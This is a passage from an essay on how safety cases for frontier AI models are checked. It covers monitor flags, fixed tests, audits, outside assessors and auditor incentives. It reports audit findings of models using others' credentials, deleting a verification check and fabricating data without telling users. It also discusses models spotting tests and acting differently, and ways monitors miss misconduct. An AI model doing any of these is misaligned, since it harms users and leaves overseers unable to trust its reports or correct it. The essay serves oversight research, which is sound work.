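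Fixed tests do not depend on the monitor's flags. OpenAI builds a set of tasks around a known failure, such as attacking infrastructure outside the task or concealing an obstacle from the user, and judges the responses against defined criteria. If a language model applies the criteria, someone has to validate that model too, so Question 2 still applies. OpenAI concedes that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

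Observation of training and real use depends most on flags, since they help the company decide whether to continue a training run. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI also compares models by simulating anonymised real conversations. In the comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the monitor rated the simulated results, so that evidence depended on flags too. If a safety case cites a falling flag count as proof of better behaviour, approval should wait under question 5 until somebody has checked a random sample of unflagged activity.

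The third kind of evidence comes from audits in which AI agents try to provoke misconduct. According to HeadTopics, these audits found models that used another person's credentials to finish a task, removed a verification check that was delaying their work, and fabricated substitute data without telling the user. People can confirm such acts from files and access records, without any flag from the production monitor. OpenAI concedes that the audits do not show how often these acts happen in real use. RBC-Ukraine reports that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. An audit may therefore find nothing because the auditor is weak.

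OpenAI says that the three sources together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. That is reasonable to the extent that their weaknesses differ, but a model that recognises tests could distort both the fixed tests and the audits. The company could also connect the three more closely by using violations that people have confirmed in audits to measure the monitor's sensitivity, since the labels on those transcripts don't come from the monitor.

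Question 2 also matters for the post's most surprising finding, that some models respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A reviewer would ask how the researchers decided that a model had respected a warning in production. If they had used a monitor that caught 90% of violations in tests and 45% in production, a model that ignored warnings equally often in both would have seemed to ignore them half as often in production.

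### The system card for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly discloses that the model helped debug its own evaluation infrastructure, so a reviewer would have to consider question 2 carefully. Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could influence that infrastructure, but reports no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals.

If reruns on an older copy of the code give the same results, the disclosure matters little. If nearly all the evidence came from changed code that nobody has checked, the reviewer should not approve the claim, even though the model probably did the work honestly.

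A finding of "no evidence" is also only as strong as the search behind it, and the same questions apply to the monitors or auditing agents that did the searching. Anthropic's experiment with trained saboteurs offers some support, but only for a claim about overt sabotage.

Anthropic has since published advice that would make such a card easier to check. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company recommends validating AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Ryan also reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but it affects question 8. If one model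 had internet access during a test and its successor did not, the successor may have fewer violations because it had fewer opportunities.

### Outside review

An outside reviewer has less reason than the developer to accept a convenient answer, but the evidence they review may still depend on the monitor. An outsider who receives only flagged transcripts knows no more about what the monitor missed than an employee with the same transcripts.

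On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months to assess these claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not encourage it.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit it.
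- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim is about the system, and the fourth is about the monitor. If Apollo looked for attempts only in behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, the third claim would depend on the fourth. Apollo should therefore settle the fourth claim first or also search unflagged activity. The agreement gives Apollo access to the monitoring systems and to training checkpoints, which should allow it to run its own tests.

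METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample records from the run itself, as question 5 requires. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI applies after training. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares this to contract work.

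The terms also limit what readers can check. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that. thezvi welcomes the projects but objects that they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, which was to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three former OpenAI safety researchers argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

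An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, published in October 2026, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Financial incentives can weaken outside review even when reviewers have good access. Under some policy proposals, governments would license private auditors, and AI developers would choose and pay them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant competitor if one agency refused the top rating. Scholl concedes that auditors can suffer for their failures, since Arthur Andersen lost its customers after Enron collapsed. But the accountants of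 FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. A safety case should therefore record who chose and paid the outside reviewer, and whether another reviewer had already declined to approve it.

### How much rigour to expect now

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the safety cases proposed for frontier AI with safety engineering practice. They object that most proposals focus on the decision to deploy. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only one part of the argument. The AI proposals, in their view, treat a system as safe because the developer found nothing wrong with it at the end. They also criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to a claim, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. A safety case of that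 kind can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided.

Both criticisms apply to monitors. The weight of "We could not find anything wrong" as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a problem. The circular labels went unnoticed where the case put a test report under a claim without explaining how the report supported it.

Bloomfield and Rushby use aviation to explain why evidence from development matters. Airliners need a critical failure rate of about one in a billion hours, which would take roughly 115,000 years of testing to demonstrate. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about 50%. But if careful development has already made engineers 95% confident that the system contains no critical faults, Bloomfield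 and Rushby calculate that the same n hours make another 10 × n without a critical failure likely. The good record is stronger evidence because the engineers had a separate reason to expect it. For a monitored system, the developer must also know that failures would have been noticed, because misconduct is easier to miss than a crash and the record may look perfect when it is missed.

Developers reply that they cannot yet supply that prior confidence for AI. OpenAI's guidelines treat full safety cases as something to work towards. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Reports Six New Cases Of AI Models Showing Misaligned Behavior* (2026) reports the company's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding capabilities at maximum speed indefinitely. The developers' technical point is hard to dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby, who leave the special problems of AI to other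 papers, consider near-complete understanding of how a system works essential to justified confidence, and nobody has that understanding of a large language model.

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is new but maintain that the older methods still apply. OpenAI has partly moved towards their position, since its guidelines cover training and it now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to release. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object to a case that covers only training, because they criticise proposals that divide a model's life into separate cases.

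The disagreement affects the steps and questions above less than the decision that follows. Recording who labelled a test case requires no understanding of neural networks, so the difficulty of AI doesn't excuse leaving it out. If the missing evidence can't be obtained, the developer can accept more doubt or give the system less freedom. OpenAI has partly taken the second option by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and deciding to train its frontier models without live internet access.
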